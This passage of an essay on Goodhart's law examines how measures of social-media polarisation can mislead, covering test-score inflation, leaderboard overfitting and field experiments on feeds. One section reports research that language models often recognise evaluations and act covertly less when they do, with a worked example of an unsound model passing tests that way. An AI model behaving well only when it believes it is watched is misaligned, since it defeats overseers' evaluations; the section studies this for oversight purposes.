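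But it also means choosing methods by their survey results. If the second method has a high pass rate because it happens to teach feeds a trick for passing the survey, the company has selected for that trick.

### Selection without training

That worry applies to this reply more generally. Measuring polarisation won't reduce it unless the survey affects what the company does. But if the company rejects a feed because of a bad result, it is using the survey to select feeds, and selection is a form of optimisation pressure. A critic could say that the regress has moved from the training algorithm to the managers who read the survey.

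Choosing among a few finished feeds does exert selection pressure, as the critic says, but far less than training does. Suppose each feed's survey score is its true value plus noise, both following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company trains several feeds and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Number of feeds | Winner's survey score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
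|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

These are averages over many repetitions. About half of the winner's score is always luck, which is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. But the company still gets about 70% of the improvement a perfect measure would give, and choosing from more feeds never makes the average result worse.

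That last part holds only if none of the candidates has a high score that hides a low true value. Suppose one feed in 1,000 happens to score 6 on the survey but has a true value of −3. A company choosing from ten feeds will almost never have such a feed among them, so the average true value of its choice is still about 1. A company choosing from 1,000 feeds has a 63% chance of having at least one, and the average falls to about −1. Selection puts little pressure on the survey when there are few candidates and nobody has shaped them to pass it.

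The second condition is easy to break. When a feed fails, the engineers will want to know why, so they read the survey answers, guess at the cause, change something and try again. After a dozen rounds, the survey has influenced the feed's design even though it was never part of the reward formula. This process is slower than training, and the engineers can refuse to use a trick they notice. But a company that wants to use its measure only for evaluation still has to limit what it tells the people who build the feed, which will frustrate them.

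### Checking the winner with a second measure

The company can correct for the winner's luck if it has a second measure whose errors are independent of the survey's. It uses the survey to choose the best of ten feeds, then applies the second measure to that feed, such as by counting how often users report an argument with a relative about politics. The winner averages 2.2 on the survey. It averages 1.1, its true value, on the second measure, which the company didn't use to choose the feed.

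The check is less reliable if the two measures share some of their errors. When they share half of the noise (by variance), the winner averages about 1.6 on the second measure, so the company discovers only half of its mistake. If they share all the noise, the second measure gives the same score as the first, and the company learns nothing from the check.

So a check needs to use a measure that played no part in the selection. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a trial of alternative feeds, did this by ranking posts with one measure and judging the results with another. Schools have done this for much longer.

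### What a test without stakes found in Texas and Kentucky

In the 1990s, several American states began to reward or punish schools based on their pupils' scores on a state test. Many of the same pupils also took a national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no consequences for anyone. If pupils were learning more, their scores should have risen on both tests.

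Texas had some of the most impressive results, known as the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with the state's NAEP results. *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) did the same for maths in Kentucky, where schools could earn rewards or face sanctions, and in Maine, where the state mainly published the results.

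| Pupils and years | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, fourth-grade reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations | 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations |
| Kentucky, fourth-grade maths, 1992–96 | 5% to 14% proficient | 13% to 16% proficient |
| Kentucky, eighth-grade maths, 1992–96 | 13% to 28% proficient | 14% to 16% proficient |
| Maine, fourth-grade maths, 1992–96 | 0.39 standard deviations | 0.03 standard deviations |
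| Maine, eighth-grade maths, 1992–96 | 0.34 standard deviations | 0.16 standard deviations |

The Texas ranges cover different racial groups. Reading scores on NAEP rose by about as much in Texas as in the country as a whole. Texas did much better than the nation in fourth-grade maths, with NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, but its gains on the state test were larger still.

The two tests even showed opposite trends in the score gap between black and white pupils in Texas. The gap shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the gap on the state test was about half the gap on NAEP. An official who saw only the state results would have concluded that the policy was closing the gap.

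Klein and colleagues don't know why the two tests gave such different results, but they think it plausible that many schools spent a lot of class time preparing pupils for the Texas test. Texas published the questions after every exam and wrote new ones each year, so nobody could simply memorise the answers. But the new questions looked much like the old ones, so changing them gave little protection, as in the district described in the previous section that changed its test.

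Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests generally did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But there was almost no correlation (0.02) between a school's average on the state maths test and its average on another maths test. Among individual pupils the correlation was 0.46, so the state test did measure something about pupils, but it couldn't show which schools were better. Klein and colleagues are rightly reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of the state, but a company that wanted to compare feeds would need the kind of comparison that failed here.

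In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of Kentucky's improvement was real. Klein and colleagues cite the report among the studies that found inflated scores. According to Koretz's summary, as reported in Education Week (2008), fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose sharply from 1992 to 1994 while NAEP scores fell slightly. He called the state gains "bogus". In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers credited their schools' early gains far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

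### How far to trust the comparison

A gap between two tests isn't proof of gaming. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that scores on a test based on a state's own curriculum should rise more than scores on a general one, because teachers are teaching that curriculum. Some of the extra gain in Texas may therefore have been real learning that NAEP didn't cover. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, accept the general point and conclude that simply comparing the two trends is useful only when they differ by a very large amount. The gaps in Texas reading and Kentucky maths are probably large enough, but a company comparing two measures of polarisation might well find a smaller gap that it couldn't interpret.

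Maine's test carried lower stakes than Kentucky's, so we would expect less inflation there. Yet when Lee and colleagues put the gains on a common scale within each state, the average excess over NAEP was about the same in both, at just under 0.3. The two scales aren't identical, so the comparison between states is rough. Both states had also changed the format of their tests, and both linked each year's results only to the year before, which lets small errors accumulate. Some of what looks like gaming in these figures may come from those format changes and linking errors.

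Kentucky's own test and NAEP, the test without stakes, each served at some point as a check on the other. NAEP needed checking because the group of pupils who took it had changed. Kentucky's average on NAEP's fourth-grade reading test rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, but figures analysed by Lauress Wise show that the proportion of pupils left out of the test also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the missing pupils were weak readers, the improvement might have been an illusion. All fourth-graders took the state's test, so its results could show how such pupils had done. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) says that a researcher used those results and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

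Despite these doubts, the school record is good evidence that a measure without stakes can expose failures that one with stakes conceals. NAEP was well placed to do this because teachers had nothing to gain from preparing pupils for it. Each pupil answered only a sample of the questions, outsiders ran the sessions, and nobody received a score for any individual school.

That also suggests a way out of the dilemma about consequences. NAEP results could have consequences for a state's testing policy without having any for a particular teacher. Similarly, a company could use its survey to decide whether to abandon a whole training method, but never to score a post or reward the team that built a feed. A state under enough scrutiny could still start excluding weak pupils, but the pressure affects fewer decisions, and less often.

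Koretz argues in American Educator's *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability* (2017) that a test designed and used to hold schools to account can't also provide honest monitoring, particularly under pressure to raise scores. He adds that few people want a second measure that might distract from the first. The *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) criticises test developers for first gathering evidence that a score is valid and leaving others to worry about its use in accountability. Similarly, a polarisation survey that works well when nothing depends on its results needs checking again once a launch depends on them.

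### Reusing reserved data

A measure can become less reliable even if nobody trains on it, because each evaluation on reserved data reveals a little information about that data. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* how unreliable this can make scores in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit answers to a hidden test and see their results on a public leaderboard.

A simple version of their attack goes like this:

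1. The hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant who knows nothing submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees the score for each.
2. He keeps the sheets that scored above 500. On the sheets that scored below 500, he reverses every answer, so that they too are now slightly better than chance.
3. He answers each question by majority vote among the 100 sheets.

His combined sheet should score about 600. With 1,000 sheets, it would score nearly 790. On new questions he would still get about 500, because he has learned only the quirks of this test.

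Simply submitting the best of his random sheets would have been much less effective. The best of 100 would score about 540, and the best of 1,000 about 550. Most of the damage comes from using earlier scores to construct later answers. Engineers do something similar by accident, though less efficiently, when they keep combining features of the feeds that did best with the same 1,000 surveyed users.

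Both well-known remedies reveal less information. Under Blum and Hardt's method, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Most of the random sheets would then leave the displayed score unchanged, so the contestant couldn't tell which ones to reverse. The method in *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lets an analyst ask many questions about a reserved dataset. If the ordinary data and the reserved data give nearly the same answer, the analyst sees only the answer from the ordinary data. If they differ, the analyst sees the reserved answer with some random noise added. The reserved data therefore lose their freshness mainly when they show that the ordinary data gave a misleading answer.

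A company could do the same by having a separate team run the survey and report only "pass" or "fail". It could also survey new users each time, which prevents a feed from fitting the quirks of one panel. But new users don't help if the questions are flawed. A feed that makes people like their own side less would pass the original survey formula with any sample of users.

In ordinary machine learning, reusing a test has usually done less damage than these worst cases suggest, perhaps because researchers are trying to build good systems and aren't attacking the test. That's reassuring for a company with honest engineers and a moderate number of tests. It is less reassuring if an automated system chooses what to try next, since it may run thousands of trials and use every score.

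### Systems that recognise a test

So far the feed has behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, but a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%, and guessing would score 50%.

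A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that some do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they tested models for covert behaviour, such as withholding information from the people they were working for. Models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, and the experiments suggested that this awareness was part of the cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has since become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

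In the filtering example, this would let more unsound models pass, and the test could lose most of its value even if nobody trained on it. Suppose an unsound model detects the test 60% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 64% of the time instead of 10%. If sound models still pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.4, and only about 14% of the models that pass are sound.

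Keeping a measure out of training is also harder than it sounds. Training on one measure can weaken a related measure that nobody trained on, because a system that learns to satisfy the first may also learn to satisfy the second. Developers have also accidentally trained on a signal they meant to reserve, more than once, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes (CoT, or "chain of thought", is a model's written reasoning).

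Measures of social harm have one advantage over laboratory tests, which have to imitate real use and may contain clues that they are tests. A survey of people who have used the feed for six months evaluates the feed in real use. The results could still be misleading if the feed predicted which users would be surveyed and treated them differently, but the company can reduce that risk by choosing them after the six months.

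An evaluation-only measure is useful only if the company acts on a bad result, even when that means scrapping a feed it has spent months on. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but the company released it anyway.

### Testing for harms that take years

For polarisation, the nearest equivalent of NAEP is a national survey of how supporters of each party feel about the other. No feed trains on such a survey and no company controls it, so it should be hard to game. But these surveys can be years apart, and they give no scores for individual feeds. Klein and colleagues regretted similar drawbacks in NAEP, which didn't run every year and gave no scores for individual schools. This ruled out the most informative comparisons.

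Suppose a survey finds that Americans dislike the other party two points more than they did two years ago. Over the same period, there was an election, prices rose, several platforms changed their algorithms, and the company released four versions of its feed. The survey can't show how much of the increase came from any one of these, so the company can't use it as a filter to accept or reject a particular version. By the time the result arrives, the company may also have stopped using the versions it would want to judge.

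The company has to run a randomised experiment to find out whether its feed caused a change in hostility. It gives some users the new feed and others the old one, then surveys both groups. Other events in the country affect both groups alike, so a difference between them is probably due to the feed.

The number of people the company needs depends on how small an effect it wants to detect. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side right after reading the algorithm's choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would need about 540 people in each group. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations could still matter across a whole country, but detecting it would take about 39,000 people in each group. Large platforms have enough users for this, but they would have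 to persuade those users to answer surveys, and they would have to repeat the experiment for every candidate feed.

The experiment also has to last as long as the harm takes to appear. If that's a year, testing ten candidates one after another takes ten years. The company could test them all at once on different users. But if only 10% of candidates are sound, nine of the ten feeds would be harmful, and most of those users would be exposed to one for a year.

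Even a long experiment can miss part of the effect. People who get the new feed talk to people who don't, and politicians and publishers adjust to what the whole public is reading. If a feed makes politicians harsher, users in both groups will hear the harsher speeches, so comparing the groups will show no difference. The company could randomise whole towns instead of individuals, which would capture the effects of arguments between neighbours. But there are far fewer towns than users, so small effects would be harder to detect, and every town would still hear the same national politicians.

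## Whether a measure of polarisation tracks the harm

An experiment can show that a feed changed people's answers to a survey, but the company still has to decide what the survey should ask. Researchers define polarisation in several ways, and a feed can improve by one definition and worsen by another, even if nobody has tried to game either. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, report that the field has no standard definition of an echo chamber. Whether a study finds echo chambers depends strongly on how it measures them.

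### Five families of measure

The simplest measures look at how far apart people's opinions are. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, put each person's opinion *z* on a scale from −1 to 1. They square its distance from the average opinion and add up the results for all *n* people:

**spread = (*z*<sub>1</sub> − average)² + … + (*z*<sub>n</sub> − average)²**

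The spread is 0 if everyone agrees and *n* if half the people are at each extreme. Groups whose opinions are distributed differently can have the same spread. Two camps of 100 people each, one at −0.5 and the other at 0.5, have a spread of 50. So does a group of 150 neutral people with 25 more at each extreme, although few people would call that group evenly divided in two.

Affective polarisation concerns feelings, so researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer". Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, asked Americans how they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 (very cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very warm). The measure is the difference between the two answers:

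**thermometer gap = warmth towards own side − warmth towards the other side**

The gap averaged about 40 points among their participants.

Network measures need no survey, only records of who follows or talks to whom. A common one is modularity, which indicates how far a network has separated into clusters:

**modularity = share of connections within groups − share expected by chance**

If two parties have the same number of supporters and the same number of connections, random connections would link supporters of the same party half the time. If 90% of connections do so, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

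Classifiers rate posts instead of people. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, used a language model to rate political posts for eight anti-democratic attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and social distrust. A post's score is the sum of its eight ratings, and a feed's score could be the average of its posts' scores.

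Bridging means increasing understanding and trust between people on different sides of a divide, so that they can cooperate or at least argue productively. A bridging score rewards posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. X's Community Notes follows this idea when it chooses which notes to display. One of the feeds in Stray and colleagues' experiment used a simple version, with a language model estimating how valuable, interesting and engaging each party's average supporter would find a post, from 1 to 5:

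**bridging score = the lower of the two parties' approval scores**

Only classifiers and bridging scores give a number for each post, so a company training its feed would probably have to use one of them and hope that the thermometer gap, or whatever else it cared about, also improved.

### How the measures come apart

The thermometer gap has the same flaw as the company's original survey formula. If a user's warmth towards her own party drops from 80 to 50 while she still rates the other at 20, the gap falls from 60 to 30, even though she dislikes the other party as much as before.

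Opinions can also change without any change in hostility. When Gauthier and colleagues moved users to X's algorithmic feed, some of the users' political opinions shifted, but Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation did not. Conversely, two groups may agree on nearly every policy and still despise each other.

Hostile content and separation don't always go together either. Slachmuijlder's *How Polarizing Is Your Feed?* describes a measure called the polarization footprint, which combines the amount of language attacking identity groups, how rarely commenters challenge such language, and how little users' feeds overlap. Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation, tried it on the feeds of volunteers in Kenya in 2025. Facebook had middling results for the first two, but its users' feeds overlapped much more than those on X or YouTube, where users saw entirely separate content.

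Anyone who combines such results into one score has to decide how much each part counts. Suppose platform A scores 6 for hostility and 2 for separation, while platform B scores 4 and 5. With equal weights, B looks more polarising, by 9 to 8. If hostility counts double, A looks more polarising, by 14 to 13. Slachmuijlder suggests that governments could use the footprint to tax platforms, and the choice of weights would then determine which platform paid more.

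### When reducing disagreement increases polarisation

Chitra and Musco found a case in which improving one measure makes another much worse. They used a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person has a fixed private opinion and a changing expressed opinion. At each step, people replace their expressed opinion with an average of their private opinion and their contacts' expressed opinions, giving more weight to closer contacts.

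Chitra and Musco added a network administrator who can strengthen some connections and weaken others, much as a company does when it adjusts a feed. The administrator tries to reduce disagreement between people who are in contact:

**disagreement = sum over connected pairs of (strength of connection × squared difference in opinion)**

This represents a company's wish to raise engagement by showing people content they are likely to agree with. Opinions settle, the administrator adjusts the connections, and the two steps repeat.

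Reducing disagreement can increase the spread of opinion, as in this example of a network of four people. Two have private opinions of 1 and two of −1, and each person is connected to the other three at strength 1. Their expressed opinions settle at 0.2 and −0.2, because each person hears from two opponents and only one ally. The spread of opinion is then 0.16, and disagreement is 0.64. If the administrator cuts every connection between the two sides, people hear only from their ally and go back to expressing 1 or −1. Disagreement falls to 0, because nobody is connected to anyone they disagree with, but the spread rises 25-fold, to 4.

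Chitra and Musco's administrator could change only a limited part of the network. On networks taken from Reddit and Twitter, changing 40% of the total connection strength increased the spread of opinion more than 40-fold. *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* (2021), a review of this kind of model, concludes that there is a tradeoff between polarisation and disagreement. A company that trained its feed to reduce disagreement between connected users could truthfully report success while its users' opinions moved further apart.

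The 40-fold figure comes from a simulation and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Chitra and Musco show that a standard type of artificial network starts in a "fragile consensus", where opinions differ so little that even a moderate increase in their spread is a large multiple of the starting value. In the model, contact with the other side also always pulls people's opinions closer together. If contact sometimes hardens real people's opinions, separating them would do less damage than it does in the model. Chitra and Musco note that other researchers question how large the effect of such filtering is in practice.

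They also found that a slight change to the administrator's objective greatly reduced the effect on polarisation while raising disagreement by at most 5%. This suggests that a company that knows about both measures can sometimes use one to correct the other with little loss.

### Turning a survey into a score for posts

A company can't ask every reader how each post changed their feelings about the other party. Jia and colleagues therefore propose a "societal objective function", which is a score for posts derived from an established concept in social science. They built one in three steps:

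1. They took the eight anti-democratic attitudes from earlier political science research, where survey questions for them already existed.
2. They turned the questions into instructions for rating posts, and people rated a set of political posts by hand.
3. They adapted the instructions into prompts so that GPT-4 could do the rating.

An experiment with 1,380 American partisans then tested whether ranking by this score affected readers. Some participants saw a feed that used the human ratings to place high-scoring posts lower. Their partisan animosity was 0.25 standard deviations lower than that of participants who saw a feed ranked by engagement. Replacing the high-scoring posts reduced animosity by 0.20 standard deviations. Neither change reduced participants' engagement or made them rate the feed as worse.

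GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.75. When Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 558 people and GPT-4's ratings, placing high-scoring posts lower in the feed again reduced animosity, by 0.25 standard deviations. This is good evidence that developers can define and measure at least one form of polarising content. But the participants read a prepared feed of political posts, and people's own feeds are mostly about other things.

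### Ten days on X

Several of the same researchers then tried the score on real feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Science published in 2025. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X who had some politics in their feeds and had them install a browser extension that could reorder posts as they loaded.

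A language model counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed, and Piccardi and colleagues flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for one group and added more of them for another over the course of a week. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

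| Feed | Change in flagged posts seen | Warmth towards the other party after the experiment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More flagged posts | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The effects are small, and both intervals come close to zero, but the effects point in opposite directions, as expected if the flagged posts caused them. Piccardi and colleagues asked about the other party only, so cooler feelings towards one's own side can't explain the result. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

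The experiment also gives some reason to doubt the score's design. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that posts expressing three of the eight attitudes predicted colder feelings: partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation between the parties and a biased view of political facts. If the other five attitudes have little effect on readers, a score that counts all eight equally will penalise some posts for the wrong reasons.

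### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested more feeds for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five new ranking systems or left their feeds unchanged. They measured affective polarisation with an index that combined the thermometer gap with a question about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party.

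The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Feed | What it changed | Polarisation index | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and outrage down | −0.042† | −0.016 |
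| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should like | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044† | −0.068† |
| All five together | | −0.027† | −0.038† |

The thermometer gap fell by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues point out that the American gap has grown by roughly 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a fall of that size would reverse about two and a half years of growth.

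The index fell partly because participants came to like their own party less. Their feelings about the other party improved by 0.025 standard deviations, and their feelings about their own party worsened by 0.028. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, so the exact split is uncertain, but the estimates suggest that about half of the apparent improvement came from the second change. This happened without any system learning to game the index, because both changes count as progress on it.

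Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 points as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found in a shorter experiment, but the 2.1 degrees measured only warmth towards the other party. If their thermometer gap split in the same way as their index, warmth towards the other party rose by less than one degree over several months.

The finding is also less certain than it looks. The 1.5-point fall in the gap is significant only at the looser 10% level, so the headline result depends on combining the thermometer with the question about friends. Stray and colleagues planned ten main outcomes, and with that many tests, one or two can look significant by chance. The fall in the index would not be significant after a strict correction for this. But all five feeds moved the index in the same direction, and two earlier field experiments found reductions of similar size, so a small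 real effect seems more likely than none.

Only three of the ten outcomes changed: polarisation, time on the platforms and users' reported experience. Participants spent about 0.4 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.3 more on X. They also reported a worse experience when asked questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen anything "bad for the world". The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than for the improvement in polarisation. Empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, wellbeing and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

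Diverse Approval, the only feed that used a bridging score in the sense of approval from both sides, had the smallest effect on polarisation. Add News had the largest, although it was designed to increase knowledge of the news, which it did not detectably do. The estimates are too uncertain to show that one feed was better than another, but they do not support the idea that a bridging score tracks hostility better than simpler measures do.

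### Errors that nobody had to exploit

Some of the scores in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had faults before anyone could have gamed them. Stray and colleagues intended to reward nuance, but the classifier for it responded mostly to comment length, so they removed it. They also removed classifiers for profanity and sexual content because these often flagged constructive posts. A classifier for severe toxicity gave nearly the same results as the one for ordinary toxicity, so it added almost nothing.

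Stray and colleagues found these faults by looking at what the classifiers picked out, which takes fairly little work. Other scores got less scrutiny, and nobody systematically checked the language model that estimated how each party's supporters would react to a post. The feed's weak result could mean that cross-party approval has little to do with hostility, or that the model predicted approval badly. To find out which, the researchers would have needed to show the posts to Republicans and Democrats and compare their reactions with the model's predictions.

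### The null results from Meta

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta made larger changes to the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. In separate experiments, published in 2023, they put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, and showed people less from politically like-minded sources. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a visible effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

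The experiment on like-minded sources made users' feeds less one-sided, which would have counted as progress on a network measure of separation, but users' feelings about the other party did not change. Piccardi and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to show people more content from the other party had mixed results, with one field experiment finding a decrease in polarisation and another an increase. Separation is therefore a poor guide to hostility. Whether a post treats the other side with contempt seems to matter more than who wrote it.

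That may also be why the later experiments found an effect. Piccardi and colleagues argue that changes such as chronological order have more diffuse effects than a ranking that directly targets polarising posts. But the experiments ran on different platforms and during different elections, so the choice of content isn't the only possible explanation.

Small effects are also easy to miss. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each to reliably detect a change of 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer, partly because they surveyed people before and after. A null result counts against an effect that small only if its margin of error is very narrow.

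### What the field experiments did not test

The experiments are modest evidence against the most pessimistic version of the regress objection, in which a post's score would be unrelated to the harm. Researchers ranked posts by their content, and readers' answers to a separate survey improved slightly. The scores were imperfect, but they apparently contained some information about what makes people hostile.

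The experiments can't show whether that information would survive training, because, as in the Bluesky experiment, no system was learning from the results. The people who wrote posts also had no reason to adapt them to score well, because a few thousand participants scattered across Facebook, X and Reddit make no difference to a politician's reach.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, because creators would then write more constructively to reach an audience. They could be right, since the experiment also left out phones, where most people use social media, and any effects participants might have had on their friends. But the feed would reward creators for whatever raised the score, so some would write more constructively and others would look for language that the classifier mistook for constructive writing. The experiment does not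 show which response would be more common.

### Whether hostility is the harm

Even a perfect measure of affective polarisation would be a proxy if the harm people fear is political violence or the decline of democracy. Stray and colleagues cite research linking hostility between parties to political intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and, in some cases, violence. But they acknowledge that other scholars have found only limited evidence for the links to undemocratic attitudes and violence. These scholars include Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, who published "Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not" in 2023.

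If the sceptics are right, a company could remove all hostility between its users without changing the risk to democracy. This would be an example of the causal kind of Goodhart's law. One earlier study found a treatment that reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is too imprecise to settle whether the sceptics are right, even though the polarisation index fell and support for violence did not. The estimated change in support for violence is an increase of 0.020 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.015 to a rise of about 0.055. If support for violence had fallen half as much as hostility did, the fall would have been about 0.014, which is within that range. Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, so the effects may not have been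 limited to feelings about parties.

A company could reasonably want to reduce hostility for its own sake, since hostility spoils friendships and makes compromise harder. But it should then claim only that it has reduced hostility, not that a smaller thermometer gap has made the country safer.

### Whether less division is better

A different objection is that reducing division could itself do harm. *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) responds to Aviv Ovadya's proposal that platforms rank posts by how well they bridge divides. Clyde agrees that engagement ranking is bad for democracy but doubts that any fixed metric can support democracy. He mainly fears that a platform that over-optimised a bridging metric would come to treat pluralism as a problem. It would soften political speech and silence some views altogether, although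 extreme positions sometimes move a society forward. He asks, for example, whether climate campaigners should have to tone down bad news.

He also doubts that an algorithm can reproduce what happens when citizens deliberate in person. People who spend several days discussing an issue with a trained moderator may change their minds, but they leave with opinions they have thought about and can endorse. A ranking algorithm that selects agreeable posts may produce similar survey results without that reflection.

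Defenders of bridging reply that they don't want consensus. Stray and colleagues write that they aim to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not to eliminate it. This is a good answer to the charge that they have the wrong goal, but Clyde fears what happens when a platform optimises a metric, and some of the metrics do penalise dissent.

Suppose a bridging score is the lower of the two parties' approval scores. A stark warning about climate change might get 5 from one party's supporters and 2 from the other's, so it would score 2 and rank below a pleasant post about national parks that gets 3 from both. Diverse Approval replaced all political posts in participants' feeds with ones that scored at least 3 from each side, which would have excluded the warning. Challenging Stereotypes filtered the posts it added to exclude very pessimistic ones and strongly partisan ones from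 either side. These choices are defensible in an experiment on a few thousand volunteers, but if a large platform made them for everyone, campaigners would have good reason to complain.

The spread of opinions is even less suitable for anyone who values constructive conflict, because it scores best when everyone agrees. A classifier for anti-democratic attitudes is less restrictive, although one of its eight attitudes is opposition to bipartisanship, which can be a principled position. The feeling thermometer fits the stated aim best, particularly if the company asks only about the other side, since people can hold extreme views on policy and still feel warmly towards those who disagree. But the thermometer requires a survey, so a company that wants to train its feed has to use scores for posts instead, against which Clyde's objection is strongest.

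## How much optimisation a measure can take

In the experiments on X, a classifier for anti-democratic posts tracked hostility fairly well when nobody had a reason to fool it. Whether the regress is benign or vicious depends on how long a measure stays accurate once people have a reason to game it.

How fast a measure fails depends partly on who is gaming it. The trained system games it because training reinforces whatever scores well. Publishers, politicians and others whose posts the system scores game it because a good score brings them an audience. The organisation that reports the number games it by choosing changes that improve the number over changes that help. A company can stop training its feed overnight, but publishers will keep adapting as long as the score determines who sees their posts.

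### Meaningful social interactions

One well-documented case involved both Facebook and publishers. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave product managers a new goal. Until then they had tried to show users relevant content, and now they were to get friends and relatives to interact more with each other. He cited research finding that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

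*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, describes what happened next, using internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reviewed in 2021. The documents also show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that the company had a less public motive, the fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave points for each interaction that a post produced:

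| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. It arranged the news feed to produce as much MSI as possible.

Facebook introduced MSI as a fix for a feed that encouraged passive viewing. But its points did not distinguish kind comments from furious ones. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If only half of those comments counted as significant, that half earned as many points as 240,000 likes.

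BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about this in autumn 2018. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", while videos and articles about self-care or animals hardly reached anyone. BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

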